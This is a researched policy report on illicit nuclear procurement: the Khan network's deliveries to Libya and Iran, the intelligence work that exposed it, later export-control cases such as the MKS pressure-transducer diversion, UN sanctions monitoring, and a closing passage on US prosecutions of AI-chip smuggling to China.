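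The police also showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. The experts said such parts could fit many industrial machines, and that identifying the assembly would require seeing much more of it.

This finding calls for caution, partly because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company, which gave the police a motive to clear it. American officials reportedly doubted the police account, as Breivik and Toft note in *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The police also wrote that the aluminium SCOPE bought was not a controlled material, which was at best incomplete. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), obtained hundreds of documents from the Singapore metal dealer that supplied SCOPE. A June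 2002 invoice to Urs Tinner at SCOPE, published in ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), includes tubes of a kind that appears on nuclear dual-use lists. ISIS writes that another Malaysian company nearby turned them into rotors for the older type of centrifuge.

None of this proves that SCOPE's managers knew the purpose. Tinner would have had less reason to hide drawings from colleagues who knew about the plan, so the police are probably right that most of the staff didn't know.

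Johan Meyer, who owned the South African company Tradefin, told prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant. Daniel Geiges, an engineer who worked with him, told the BBC that he knew it was going to Libya. The police thought that some of the European suppliers who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s also understood what they were selling. Many others sold ordinary industrial goods and had no way of knowing what they would be used for.

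### What had reached Libya by the end of 2003

Libya had received a great deal of equipment but did not have a working plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (completed May 2004, later updated) gives the fullest account of the deliveries.

| Item | Received by December 2003 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Older Pakistani centrifuges | 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 more | Rotors and magnets for the 200 |
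| 10,000 newer centrifuges | Two test machines and large numbers of stationary parts | All the rotating parts for the 10,000 |
| Supporting equipment for the 10,000 | Some items, still in their boxes | The gas-handling equipment |
| 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich | About 2 tonnes | About 18 tonnes |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | Machine tools, from late 2001 | Some tubing that Libya had paid for |
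| Nuclear weapon design | Drawings and notes, in late 2001 or early 2002 | Reportedly some important details |

Without rotors, the stationary parts could not enrich uranium. Tradefin had tried to make the steel rotors and failed. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the components for the newer machines in unopened boxes, which supports Libya's statement that it had not begun to assemble them.

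Libya made slow progress even with the older machines. It first tested one successfully in October 2000, five years after restarting the programme. It then began to install three small cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but had completed none when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. RUSI's commentary mentions the poor quality of some of Khan's second-hand goods and Libya's limited ability to use what it bought. The estimate of four or five years to a working plant therefore looks optimistic, since it depends on the network solving the rotor problem and Libya learning to run thousands of machines.

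### How intelligence agencies got inside the network

Western governments had early clues that Khan was selling as well as buying. The CIA heard in 1989 that he was supplying Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Robert Einhorn, who worked on proliferation at the State Department, told the newspaper that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but thought he was probably arranging imports. James Lawler, a retired CIA officer who led operations against the network, says the agency was very slow to realise Khan had become a seller.

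The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, based on a 2025 interview with Lawler, reports that the agency then turned to front companies, the method the buyers themselves used. From the mid-1990s it set up companies abroad that posed as suppliers of nuclear equipment. When buyers approached them, the CIA could learn who was in the trade and sell them goods that its technicians had sabotaged. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full time.

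Khan's expansion also made him easier to watch. American agencies found it very hard to spy on his laboratory in Pakistan, but the Libyan order required phone calls, emails and deliveries among people in many countries. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, noted in April 2000 that Khan was linked to sales of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. That September it reported that the network was starting to mass-produce components. By March 2002 it knew that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia.

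The CIA also recruited Urs Tinner, as early as 2000 according to some reports, though Swiss prosecutors dated his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. ISIS favours the later date because in faxes from March 2002 SCOPE complained, at Tinner's request, about poor-quality aluminium tubes, and a CIA informant would have had little reason to want good parts. But an informant also has to keep his employer's trust, so Tinner may have requested the complaint while already working for the CIA.

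Lawler's recollections need similar care. He was speaking more than twenty years later about an operation he is proud of, and few public records exist to check his account against. He remembers the ship seized in 2003 carrying hundreds of thousands of components, but the Malaysian police list of the seized parts adds up to about 25,000.

### From the BBC China to Khan's confession

In March 2003 a son of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, offered to talk to British intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Talks continued through the summer without a result. In August British intelligence received a tip that centrifuge parts were about to leave Malaysia for Libya, and American satellites helped track the shipment. In Dubai the network moved the parts to the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Tripoli.

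After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, German and Italian authorities helped divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where it docked on 4 October 2003. By one account, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five, which held aluminium parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for a little over a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered.

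The search missed at least one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had given up its programme by then and reported the container to the IAEA. Tahir told Malaysian police that the ship had also carried a Turkish supplier's goods for the machine shop, which had gone through untouched. He said he sent more equipment, this time electrical, from Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived too. The police found it odd that nobody had stopped these shipments. The officials probably had good information about one consignment and much less about the others.

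On 10 November a CIA officer and an officer from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, met the head of the Malaysian police's Special Branch. They told him about Tahir, SCOPE and the seized boxes, and asked for help. The prime minister ordered an investigation three days later. Police collected company records and delivery notes and questioned Tahir, who named other middlemen. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya, because its paperwork recorded the shipments only as far as Dubai. An investigator who had only the factory's records would have seen a Malaysian engineering firm selling metal parts to a trading company in a permitted country.

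American and British officials used the cargo to show Libya how much they knew. Lawler recalls a silence before the Libyans admitted to having a nuclear programme. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction. How much the seizure contributed to that decision is debatable. Gaddafi had wanted better relations and an end to sanctions since the late 1990s, and the invasion of Iraq that spring had probably added to the pressure. Libya had also opened the talks before the seizure. But the seizure made it much harder for Gaddafi to conceal the centrifuge programme while giving up other weapons.

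In a New York hotel room that autumn, Tenet had already confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with evidence against Khan. Early in 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, phoned Musharraf to say the United States would soon make the case public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February. Musharraf pardoned him almost at once but kept him under house arrest. The seized parts helped in these talks because the United States could show them to other governments without revealing all the sources that had led to the ship.

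Investigators learned much of what is now known only after the network collapsed. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, and the agency compared them with shipping papers and interviews with network members. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) reports that several governments had helped to confirm that the network had parts for 10,000 centrifuges made and shipped. Libya's first declaration left out its early meetings with Khan. The IAEA learned of them from network members in 2007 and then got the details from Libya.

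Other questions stayed open. The IAEA traced the route Libya's uranium hexafluoride had taken but could not confirm which country it came from. The network had begun shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002, after realising that someone was watching it.

### The dispute over waiting

American and British agencies knew in 2000 that Khan was probably supplying Libya, but they didn't act against him for more than three years. Einhorn told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could at any time have stopped the parts of the network it knew about. Officials debated whether to act at once or wait until they knew enough to destroy the network completely, and they decided to wait.

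The agencies' case for waiting depended on how the network was organised. Its members worked for separate companies in many countries, and Khan usually dealt with them individually. Arresting one or two would have warned the rest, who could have found new partners and carried on. Waiting also gave the agencies a chance to identify Khan's other customers. John Wolf, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department when Libya gave up its programme, called the operation a textbook success.

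George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, disagreed: "I don't see what was gained by waiting." He pointed to the equipment that Iran had received and to uncertainty about what North Korea had bought. In WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, the journalist Douglas Frantz, who co-wrote a book on the operation, praises the CIA for getting sources inside the network but thinks it then failed to act. Some former officials told the Los Angeles Times that the agencies had become too attached to collecting information and too worried about exposing their sources. After the September 2001 attacks, Washington also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not want to risk losing it over Khan.

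Iran's purchases are a weak argument against the decisions made after 2000, because the last known contact between Iran and the network was in 1999, before the agencies understood the network well. In Iran's case, it is fairer to criticize officials for failing to follow up their earlier clues.

Libya is the better test, and the delay had real drawbacks. While the agencies watched, Libya received uranium hexafluoride, the machine shop, three of SCOPE's four shipments and the weapon design. It later surrendered all of these, but nobody could have counted on that in 2001. The design may also have spread further. IAEA investigators found that network members had weapons documents, and were disturbed to learn that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form and so easy to copy. Wolf did not know whether either government had learned of the design before Libya gave up its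 programme.

Sabotage may have reduced the harm. Urs Tinner has said he falsified some centrifuge components, and Lawler says the CIA's front companies sold defective goods. There is no public record of how much of this equipment reached Libya. According to Corera, the agencies also considered attacking the Malaysian factory but rejected the idea.

Waiting seems reasonable in 2000 and 2001, when the agencies were still learning who was involved. It is harder to defend from mid-2002. By then the agencies knew about the production in Malaysia, and the network had started to destroy its records, so each further month was likely to yield less evidence. By January 2003 British assessors were seriously worried about how far Libya might get, but the seizure did not come for another nine months. The result also depended on luck, because Libya opened the talks. Waiting also did not let the agencies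 shut down the whole network. In 2005 European investigators told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it seemed to be buying for Pakistan again.

### Prosecutions and the role of the Pakistani state

Courts punished few of the people involved, and most of the sentences were light. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by early 2007. Sentences ranged from fines to just over seven years in prison. The longest went to a German middleman who had falsified end-user statements for goods going to Pakistan, not Libya.

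Malaysia never tried Tahir. Police detained him in May 2004 under a law that allowed indefinite detention without trial and freed him in June 2008, the Taipei Times (2008) reported. South African prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer, whose testimony led to other arrests. According to the source notes in ISIS's *Libya* (2010), Geiges and his employer, Gerhard Wisser, made a plea agreement in September 2007, and prosecutors attached a statement by Tahir to it. Both men received suspended prison sentences. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in 2008, after procedural mistakes had forced an earlier trial to start again. The three Tinners made a plea deal in Switzerland and were convicted in 2012, but none had to return to prison.

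Secrecy was one reason for this record. Swiss authorities asked the United States for information about the Tinners and got none, possibly because of the family's work for the CIA. The Swiss government also destroyed many of the case files, which included weapon designs. Four governments did not answer German requests for help with Lerch's trial. In other cases, such as SCOPE's, the law was too weak to support a charge. Tahir's statements alone were also not enough. He named a British businessman as the supplier of the Libyan machine shop, but the man denied being part of the network, and investigators closed the case without charging him.

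Pakistan prosecuted nobody. It also refused to let foreign investigators question Khan in person, so they could not test his claim that he had acted without the government's permission.

Breivik and Toft find it implausible that powerful people in Pakistan knew nothing. Khan's laboratory could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect what it sent abroad. Tahir said that centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory's staff handed out brochures for nuclear products and told a reporter that the government had approved everything on offer for export.

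There is also evidence that Khan had a good deal of independence. Most of the parts for the 10,000 centrifuges came from companies outside Pakistan and never needed to pass through the country. Musharraf imposed audits on the laboratory and removed Khan as its head in March 2001, while the Libyan order was under way. Lawler says Khan was paying some Pakistani generals, but that this did not necessarily make the sales state policy. Corera thinks Khan mostly acted alone in the Libyan deal, though officials probably knew about his exchanges with North Korea.

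Most likely, some officers helped Khan or deliberately ignored what he was doing, and the government never decided to arm Libya. Khan died in 2021, and the question may never be settled.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative and Resolution 1540

Governments now have two further tools against such networks. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the So San, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the ship go because no law prohibited the sale. President George W. Bush announced one of the two tools, the Proliferation Security Initiative, the following May, four months before the BBC China docked at Taranto.

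More than 100 governments have endorsed the initiative's shared promises on interdiction. They agree to share information quickly, search suspect ships in their own ports and waters, and consider letting other governments board ships that fly their flag. The initiative is not a treaty and gives no government new legal powers. This limit matters most on the high seas, where a search normally needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies. The United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registers to get that consent faster.

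Germany and Italy helped bring the BBC China into a port where Italian officials had authority to search it, so nobody had to board it at sea. Through this kind of cooperation, the initiative can shorten the time between a warning and a search, but officials still need someone to tell them which ship to stop and which containers to open, as they did here.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, deals with the weak national laws that the network had exploited. It requires every UN member to prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. The controls must cover transshipment, brokering and financing as well as exports. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the resolution binds Pakistan. Its main weakness is enforcement. States must adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws,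 but largely decide what that means. A UN committee reviews their reports and can arrange help, but it cannot punish a state that does little.

Malaysia passed a broad export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in 2010, six years after its police found that SCOPE had broken no law. Resolution 1540 does not cover AI chips, because it applies only to weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials. The Malaysian law covers more, and in July 2025 the government used it to require permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips.

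## Iran's purchases of centrifuge parts and instruments

Iran was the Khan network's first known customer, more than ten years before Libya placed its large order. Although Iran bought much less than Libya, it built far more centrifuges. By November 2007 it had installed 2,952 at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and was feeding uranium into them. Iranian workshops were making components by then, often from imported metal.

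### Drawings and parts from the Khan network, 1987 to 1999

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had signed nuclear contracts with Western companies worth about $10 billion. The contracts lapsed, and most of Iran's attempts to buy nuclear technology elsewhere in the 1980s failed. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had therefore decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the government's nuclear agency, wrote to the prime minister about the plan and asked that everyone treat it "fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the plan five days later.

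A foreign intermediary's offer from that year survives as one handwritten page. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the offer listed a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran says it took only the drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges, and bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers. Iran also received 15 pages, which it says it never requested, on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons.

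Iran said that only three researchers worked on centrifuges until 1993. The network then made a second offer. Iran claimed that the sellers had approached it first, but the IAEA could not confirm this. Between 1994 and 1996, Iran received two shipments containing parts for 500 centrifuges of the older Pakistani design and a duplicate set of drawings. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods, but the UN embargo had probably kept the network from delivering them.

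Many of the parts were poor. Iran said it had 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and that the later ones dealt with bad components and technical questions. The sellers gave Iran drawings of the newer Pakistani centrifuge in 1996 as compensation, and replaced some faulty bellows in 1997. Iran said it did nothing with the drawings until 2002. The IAEA was sceptical at first, because the contractor who began work on the design then adapted it very quickly. But by 2007 the agency had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought parts for the newer machine between 1996 and 2002.

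### The buying office behind Sharif University

While the Atomic Energy Organization dealt with Khan's associates, another Iranian body, the Physics Research Center, was ordering nuclear-related goods in Europe. The center was founded in Tehran in 1989 and appears in about 1,600 telexes, which were typed messages sent over a public network. In *The Physics Research Center Telexes* (ISIS, 2012), Albright and Brannan use the telexes to argue that the center ran a secret military nuclear programme and used Sharif University of Technology as a front.

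The first orders usually came from the university's purchasing department, which gave suppliers a plausible educational reason for them, but messages about payment named the center and its head, Abbas Shahmoradi. When a European supplier could not collect payment from an Iranian bank's Frankfurt branch, the branch sent its questions to the center's telex number rather than the university's. Another telex gave Shahmoradi full authority over ordering, payment and delivery.

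The order numbers also contained codes for the center's departments. Department 2 was associated with centrifuges and department 4 with uranium conversion. Albright and Brannan report in *The Telexes* that the code for department 4 appeared in messages to a German company about ceramic balls. The center was seeking them in the name of Kala Naft, an Iranian oil and gas purchasing company. The oil industry uses such balls, so a supplier would have had little reason to question the order.

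One supplier refused to quote prices because an enquiry from the university had stated or implied that the items were for uranium enrichment. Yet in 1991 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the university and later Iran's foreign minister, had sent the same company a letter certifying that other goods were for teaching or research. Albright and Brannan think he probably knew about the deception, but the letter proves only that he knew about the purchase.

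After press reports in 1993 accused the university of buying for a secret centrifuge programme, the center used the university's name less often. That December, a senior German official said his government would block any export declared for Sharif, according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). The British government did not identify the center itself as a buyer for weapons programmes until February 1998, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*.

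Iran denies that the university was a front. Truthout's *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* argues that intelligence analysts misunderstood the intercepted telexes, and that in 2007 and 2008 Iran produced evidence that university staff had wanted the goods. This may be true of some orders, since a technical university buys a lot of laboratory equipment and Shahmoradi was also on its faculty. But this account does not easily explain the department codes. The telexes are good evidence that the center bought goods through the university, but weaker evidence of what it meant to do with them.

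### From imported parts to Iranian workshops

Iran tested centrifuges successfully in the late 1990s and decided to build a full enrichment plant. It began work at Natanz in 2001, planning for more than 50,000 machines, a hundred times as many as it could have built with the network's parts. Iran now bought vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminium abroad and made the components in domestic workshops, most of which military industries owned.

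In 2002 the Atomic Energy Organization hired a private company in Tehran to develop the newer centrifuge. The owner judged that Iran could not make the machine's steel rotor and tried a shorter one of carbon fibre. He also bought 150 magnets from abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. The cancellations kept Iran from getting magnets it wanted, but it is less clear how much this delayed the work, since his contract ended in March 2003 and he stopped work that June.

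Public reports revealed Natanz in August 2002. The following February, Iran acknowledged the site to the IAEA but said it had developed its centrifuges since 1997 from published information and computer modelling. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) reports that the agency's centrifuge specialists examined the equipment and concluded that nobody could have reached that level from published information and modelling alone. In August 2003, Iran admitted that it had received drawings through a foreign intermediary.

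### What the uranium traces showed

The IAEA then needed to find out where the equipment had come from and whether Iran had secretly enriched uranium with it. It relied partly on environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and laboratories look for microscopic uranium particles, which cleaning rarely removes completely. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows how enriched the uranium is.

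In March 2003, Iran refused to let IAEA inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where it had tested centrifuges. When inspectors got permission in August, they found that Iran had renovated the building, but they still detected particles of highly enriched uranium. By November 2004, the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at this and other sites. Iran said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent uranium-235 with centrifuges, but some particles contained about 70 per cent.

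Iran blamed the uranium contamination on imported centrifuge parts. The samples partly supported this, because imported components carried both highly and slightly enriched uranium, whereas Iranian-made ones carried mostly the slightly enriched kind. The IAEA could not be sure without samples from the country that had supplied the parts. In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to Vienna for comparison, Dawn reported. A Western diplomat said that August that the agency had traced the highly enriched uranium to Pakistan. The IAEA's *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* acknowledged Pakistan's "active cooperation" and was a little more cautious, concluding only that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the contamination.

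The evidence that tied Iran's equipment to Pakistan also helped to clear Iran of making highly enriched uranium itself. But the Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA still could not explain why uranium enriched to 36 per cent had turned up at some sites with imported parts and not at others, or why Iranian components carried a different type of uranium.

Sampling also could not reveal who had brokered the sale. Inspectors tested a place outside Iran where the network had supposedly stored the parts and found no nuclear material. Sampling could link the parts to Pakistan because uranium from there had contaminated them before Iran received them. New parts from an ordinary factory would have carried no such trace.

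### Sihai Cheng and the pressure transducers

Iran could make rotors and casings at home more easily than precise instruments. Operators of a centrifuge cascade need pressure transducers to measure the gas pressure inside it. Computer-chip and drug manufacturers use the same instruments. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, is one of the leading makers. King's College London's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014) describes MKS's products as a "chokepoint technology", meaning that some enrichment programmes could falter without them.

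Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai, had sold thousands of Chinese-made parts since 2005 to Seyed Jamili, an Iranian importer who worked for Eyvaz Technic. Eyvaz supplied vacuum equipment to Iran's enrichment plants. According to court papers cited in the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, Jamili told Cheng in 2007 that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project. In February 2009 he asked Cheng for better transducers, and Eyvaz specified a model made by MKS.

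American law prohibited sales of these transducers to Iran and required a licence for sales to China. Cheng contacted an employee of MKS's wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai. The employee set up two shell companies in China to pose as the end users, while colleagues put the names of legitimate Chinese companies on other orders. MKS's head office, which relied on its Shanghai staff to know the customers, believed the information and used it to apply to the Commerce Department for licences. The instruments therefore left the United States with genuine licences that rested on false statements.

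Between April 2009 and January 2011, Cheng ordered more than 1,000 transducers, worth over $1.8 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years* puts the number he supplied to Iran at 1,185. *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, the customs agency that investigated him, gives nearly 2,000. The lower figure is safer because prosecutors used it at the sentencing hearing. When he pleaded guilty, Cheng had admitted to sending only 185 transducers, in 2009, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors said he knew the instruments were going to Kalaye Electric, whose workshop the IAEA had sampled.

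It is not clear what first led investigators to Cheng. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (2014) mentions public photographs of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, at Natanz that show many MKS transducers attached to the cascades. Anyone who recognised the instruments would have known that Iran was getting them, but not how. If these are the widely published pictures of his April 2008 visit, they predate Cheng's first MKS order by a year, so Iran must have had another supplier.

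A related case may have led investigators to Cheng more directly. In May 2012, eighteen months before a grand jury indicted Cheng, American agents arrested Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS's Shanghai office, while he was visiting Massachusetts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) alleged that Hu and others had diverted thousands of transducers since 2007, using licences issued to real customers and to a front company. Investigators reading the Shanghai office's correspondence for Hu's case could easily have found Cheng's.

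Hu's case is less clearly linked to Iran. Stewart, Stricker and Albright (2014), in *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran*, think that his transducers probably went to the nuclear programmes of Iran and other countries. But Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) pointed out that the affidavit against Hu gave little indication that his real customers would have been refused licences. His emails indicated that some of them wanted only a few instruments and found licensing too much trouble. If so, Iran's suppliers may have taken advantage of an illegal trade among ordinary Chinese companies. The court sentenced Hu to 34 months in prison, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges*.

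British authorities arrested Cheng, the intermediary, in February 2014, when he travelled to the United Kingdom, and extradited him that December. He pleaded guilty a year later. On 27 January 2016 a judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years, which ICE called the longest American sentence ever for export violations. Ten days earlier the United States had dropped the charges against Jamili, who had placed the orders, as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran, according to Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016).

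MKS was not a target of the investigation and cooperated with it. By September 2014 it had adopted a new delivery system to make diversion harder. Other manufacturers also had to watch for resale. An Associated Press story, described in the Monterey Institute's *CNS Experts Quoted in AP Story on Iran's Nuclear Imports*, traced Swiss-made transducers through companies in Taiwan and China to an Iranian firm.

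### What the UN Panel of Experts could establish

The Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2010 to investigate breaches of its sanctions on Iran. According to its first report (UN Panel of Experts, 2011), the panel consulted governments and companies and inspected goods that states had seized. It relied heavily on governments to tell it about shipments.

The UN Panel of Experts (2014) examined 30 cases in one year. States had used intelligence to stop all but one of the shipments in third countries. Every item was dual-use, and only three were sensitive enough to appear on the control lists. States had stopped the rest under general rules about suspicious buyers or uses.

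The panel could often identify the goods. In December 2012, for instance, authorities seized 7,200 kilograms of carbon fibre from a ship bound for Iran. The panel took a sample, and the Japanese manufacturer confirmed through forensic analysis that the fibre was a controlled grade. Identifying the intended user was much harder. In eight cases the panel received no shipping documents. In others the documents named only a trading company, a freight forwarder or a private individual.

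In two cases, the UN Panel of Experts depended on the work of other investigators. The documents for a shipment of bellows named Jamili's company as the recipient, but the panel could not establish a link to Iran's nuclear programme until it saw the American indictment of Cheng and Jamili. The panel also used court papers to investigate two shipments of aluminium that left Malaysia for Iran in July 2012. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) found that the sender had the same name and address as a front company in another American case.

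The 2015 report also describes a sale that failed without any known intelligence warning. In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter, another name for an inverter, to an engineering company in Pakistan. The freight forwarders changed the destination to a company in Tehran and kept this from the manufacturer. The airline refused the cargo because its customs code matched an item on a UN list. The forwarders then sent it to Dubai, where customs officers impounded it because the documents were inconsistent. When the Pakistani company asked for a new invoice naming a buyer in Dubai, the manufacturer refused. The companies could see that something was wrong without knowing who wanted the converter.

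Governments reported no new cases of prohibited nuclear purchases in the panel's last year, while Iran and six powers were negotiating, but this is poor evidence that Iran had stopped buying. The panel could not tell whether Iran was buying less or governments were keeping quiet to protect the talks. Some states told it that Iran's buying had hardly changed, but gave no evidence. Britain reported an active procurement network associated with Kalaye Electric and Iran's main centrifuge company in April 2015, too late for the panel to investigate.

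### The legal route under the 2015 nuclear deal

The deal that Iran and the six powers reached in July 2015 limited Iran's enrichment and created a procurement channel, a legal way to buy nuclear-related goods. The channel opened in January 2016, when most UN sanctions ended and the panel closed. Before allowing a sale of goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, a government had to send the Security Council a proposal describing the goods, the end user and the end use. A working group of the countries in the deal reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation to the Council, which made the final decision. The exporting government could check the end use of dual-use goods after delivery.

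The channel was meant to make illicit buying easier to recognise. An investigator who found controlled aluminium on its way to Iran would no longer have to prove that it was for centrifuges, because selling it without approval was a violation whatever its stated purpose.

Governments used the channel much less than its designers had expected. They submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first several years, and the Council approved more than half. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and many companies then avoided Iran even where UN rules allowed a sale. The low number of proposals alone does not show whether Iran needed few listed goods, suppliers were afraid to sell, or Iran was buying elsewhere.

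Goods below the limits on the control lists usually needed approval through the channel only if the exporting government thought they might help a prohibited activity. In the panel's 2014 report, 27 of the 30 cases involved such goods. A missing approval would therefore not have proved a violation in most of the cases investigators had been finding.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. They again bar states from supplying Iran's enrichment programme, so the deal's channel for approving nuclear-related sales to Iran no longer serves a purpose. Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration as invalid, which makes consistent enforcement unlikely.

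### What interdiction could achieve once Iran made its own parts

In 1994 a government could have deprived Iran of most of its centrifuge components by intercepting the network's shipments. Twenty years later there was no comparable shipment, and experts consulted by the UN panel mostly agreed that Iran imported the material for its centrifuges and made the parts itself.

| Centrifuge part | Made in | Material |
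|---|---|---|
| Casing of the older design | Iran | Aluminium that Iran could produce |
| Rotor of the older design | Iran | Imported aluminium alloy |
| Bellows of the older design | Iran | Imported maraging steel |
| Rotor of a newer design | Iran | Imported carbon fibre |

Domestic production made interdiction less valuable. When a load of metal was seized, Iran lost time and money but still had the workshops and the people who knew how to use the next load. Orders also became harder to interpret. A finished rotor has few plausible uses outside enrichment, but Iran's petrochemical industry clearly needed many of the same valves as a nuclear plant.

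Interdiction was still useful because Iran depended on foreign producers for high-grade carbon fibre, maraging steel and good instruments. At the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, of which only about 1,000 were the newer type with carbon-fibre rotors. Technical problems may partly explain why there were so few, but scarce materials probably contributed. Controls seem to have limited the quality of Iran's centrifuges more than their number, which rose more than sixfold between late 2007 and the deal, while UN sanctions were in force.

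Foreign purchases also exposed Iran to sabotage. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that Iran's vice-president, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said in January 2025 that officials had found explosives inside a centrifuge platform bought for the nuclear programme. Zarif did not make clear when this had happened. If his account is true, someone had access to the equipment before it reached Iran and tampered with it instead of stopping the shipment.

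American sanctions in 2025 reflected Iran's mix of imports and domestic production. In April the Treasury sanctioned five Iranian companies that it said supported Iran's nuclear programme. One had bought parts abroad for the main centrifuge company, and another made aluminium. In May the State Department sanctioned Ideal Vacuum, an Iranian company that it accused of trying both to buy and to make equipment useful for weapons research. Blocking a domestic manufacturer's foreign payments may make its imports more expensive, but customs officers cannot intercept goods it makes for customers in Iran.

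By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and FRONTLINE's *Strike on Iran* (2026) describes a second round of attacks under way by March 2026. The damage could make interdiction more useful again. Replacing thousands of centrifuges and the workshops that made them would take far more foreign material than routine maintenance, unless Iran had stored enough where the bombs did not reach.

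## United States prosecutions of AI chip smuggling

Between November 2025 and October 2026, the U.S. government announced five main criminal cases over AI chips bound for China. By 8 December 2026, prosecutors had charged fifteen people in them. Most of the evidence consists of allegations that no jury has heard. The clearest admissions are the guilty pleas of Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small company in Texas, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December, also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify which defendants they involve.

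### Janford Realtor and Operation Gatekeeper

Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice. Its fake contracts named customers in Malaysia and Thailand, but its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly worked with a third defendant, Jing Chen, to find customers in China. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that they then ordered chips through Janford and another American company. The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied them with Nvidia chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

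Prosecutors describe four exports between September 2023 and November 2025. The first two allegedly took 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s and that the group received $3.89 million from China. The agents therefore knew about the group while it was still trading, but it is unclear how they found out.

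Operation Gatekeeper involved far more money. The Justice Department announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Hsu's company, Hao Global, had bought H200s and the slightly older H100s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad under labels such as "adapter modules". The local U.S. attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the plea agreement, which CyberScoop obtained, they sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses, although Dennis notes that the figure includes attempted exports.

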